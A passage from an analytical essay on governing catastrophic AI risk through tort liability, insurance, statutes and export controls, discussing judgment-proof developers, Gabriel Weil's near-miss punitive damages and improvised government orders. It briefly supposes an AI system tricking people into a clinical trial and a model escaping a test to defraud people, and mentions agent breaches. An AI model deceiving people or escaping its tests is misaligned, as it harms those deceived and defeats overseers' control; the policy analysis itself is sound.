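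New statutes can have the same gaps. Kwon and Casper note that the 2025 federal bill had no means of enforcement against a model that a company used only internally. SB 53 covers internal use, but developers send the state summaries of the risks without the underlying test data, and nobody independently verifies the summaries. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market. Perez found no other binding stop provision that applies to such models, but this one covers only a model's availability, not its further training.

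### The judgment-proof problem

Lawsuits could still prevent catastrophes if the prospect of paying damages made developers careful. But a company cannot pay more than it has. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not fully compensate the people it might harm.

Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. These figures are illustrative.

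- Expected harm: $10 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $10 billion a year
- Expected liability, at most: $1 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $1 billion a year

The developer therefore has a financial reason to care about only a tenth of the risk it creates. If a safety measure cost $2 billion a year and removed the danger completely, it would save society $10 billion a year in expected harm. But the developer would save at most $1 billion in expected liability, so it would lose money by adopting the measure. The incentive could be even weaker, because plaintiffs might fail to prove what caused the disaster, or the government might rescue the company.

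In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) tested the idea against a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He concluded that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, could pay that much, but several AI start-ups probably could not. Some of his company figures are now badly out of date. Anthropic, for example, had more than six times the $20 billion in cash and short-term investments by June 2026.

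Trout came to think that being judgment-proof was not the industry's main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if his company had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. He thinks the race for market share discourages caution at least as much as being judgment-proof does. He draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a company's behaviour depends on what is most likely to bankrupt it. A company threatened mainly by an accident may spend more on safety than is efficient, while one threatened mainly by poor sales spends too little, and less than an ordinary judgment-proof company would.

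The second case seems more like frontier AI, but nobody appears to have measured which threat affects developers' decisions more. Trout's argument is also less conclusive about the $10 trillion example, because he deliberately examined a loss that insurers could cover. The whole industry could not cover a $10 trillion loss, however well its members managed their finances.

### Gabriel Weil's proposal for near misses

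Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that developers pay for uninsurable risks when a smaller accident reveals them. In the paper's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial and tricks people into taking part. The drug injures 100 of them, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation totals $10 million. A jury also decides that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each injured participant would then receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

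American courts would find this hard at present. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which Weil admits plaintiffs could seldom prove in AI cases, though he points out that state courts could relax this rule. The size of the award is a harder problem. The punitive damages in his example are 200 times the compensation, and the US Constitution's guarantee of due process limits that multiple. If a court kept to ten times, the participants would receive $100 million in punitive damages between them, a twentieth of what the proposal requires. A state court or legislature could not simply remove the limit, although Weil notes that some precedents support higher multiples.

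The award also depends heavily on the jury's estimate of the danger. If the true chance were 0.02%, the right total would be $200 million. Weil calls making this estimate a formidable challenge but replies that any policy for reducing AI risk needs one, at least implicitly. A jury would at least know how the system had failed, whereas a regulator would have to decide beforehand. But a specialist regulator could compare many models and correct its estimate later, while a jury decides only once, about a single accident.

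Weil's approach works only if smaller accidents come first. In *The limits of liability* (2024) he accepts that it could not deter a catastrophe that would probably come without warning. In a discussion of his LessWrong post *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he also conceded that developers might learn to prevent small accidents without making a disaster less likely. He suggested basing the damages on how far preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. The agent breaches of 2026 were the kind of warning his proposal needs, but none of the affected organisations appears to have sued.

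The scheme would not cover some dangers, even with plenty of warnings. If one developer publishes research that helps its competitors catch up, the leaders may cut corners in response, but no court would hold the developer that published the research liable for that. A developer might also move abroad, and governments that build or use dangerous systems are often immune from lawsuits.

Weil, one of the strongest advocates of liability, thinks it needs help from a legislature. He would prefer legislation to years of court decisions because developers need to know in advance that they will have to pay. He also suggests requiring them to buy more insurance as their models become more dangerous.

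### Whether to leave catastrophic risk to new statutes

Weil was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Ball also sees a limited role for tort law. He thinks it can deal reasonably well with the many harms that people and businesses will cause with AI, but is a poor way to govern the development of frontier models. He compares developers to telephone companies, which fraud victims cannot sue merely because the fraudster used a phone. He fears that a court could call nearly any misuse of AI foreseeable, because intelligence is useful for almost everything people do.

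The comparison has limits, because a phone company cannot teach its network to refuse a request for help with a weapon. Ball also made an exception in April 2025, more than a year before the Hugging Face breach, when he wrote that a developer should probably be liable if its model escaped from a test and began defrauding people.

He does not think chip controls solve the domestic problem either. The United States has used them to deny computing power to adversaries, but he thinks it would be senseless to do the same to its own economy. His alternative, private certification, needs a statute, as does Rozenshtein's proposal. Rozenshtein argues that if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off as national security assets, Congress must set the standards and the procedure.

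*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) advocates an international halt to dangerous AI development, possibly for decades, but acknowledges that there is not enough political support for one now. It therefore recommends that governments keep a halt possible by preparing the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous projects. Some of the legal means may already exist. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and Pistillo, 2025) examined more than 20 legal texts for wording that could, on certain interpretations, already apply to models in internal use.

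Perez describes a case in which early, modest work seems to have helped later. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, the office that later became CAISI, signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements remained in place after the change of administration. Perez argues that when officials wanted OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 in June 2026, their leverage came from these agreements, though the recent order against Anthropic may have mattered more.

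Investigations could help in the same way, since the FTC and the states are collecting records that lawmakers might later use, as they used the tobacco companies' documents. But no published study appears to have traced a binding control on frontier models to records from an earlier case under existing law.

The two camps partly agree, since Perez also wants new law, including a duty to keep agents stoppable and an emergency power to cut off the infrastructure they run on. They disagree mainly over how much to expect from existing law before such statutes pass. Testing agreements and document demands seem the most useful preparation, because they give officials knowledge they will need under almost any later system. Officials learn much less from a damages award or a one-off ban.

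### Whether improvised measures displace better law

Rozenshtein criticised the June order as a "standardless export letter" based on disputed facts. His argument extends naturally to the worry that such orders prevent good legislation, though he did not claim this. Officials who can improvise have less reason to ask Congress for a proper procedure, and Congress may feel less pressure to provide one.

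Ball describes a related problem with chip controls, which he calls path dependency. The Biden administration began with strict limits on a narrow range of products, a policy it called "small yard, high fence". It then extended the controls in response to smuggling and legal workarounds, until the AI Diffusion Rule covered large data centres around the world. Each extension made sense as a fix to the previous rule, but officials never had to ask whether export law was the right tool.

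There is little evidence that improvised measures have displaced statutes. The most suggestive case is the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS's November rule partly replaced, but the bill had stalled long before the rule. The June order may even have encouraged legislation, since the AI Kill Switch Act appeared a month later and its sponsor's office criticised the order.

The government's private review of models before release seems more likely to displace legislation. It gives officials early access and lets the largest developers negotiate terms that smaller competitors never see. Neither group has much to gain from replacing this arrangement with published standards, although Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has called for legislation.
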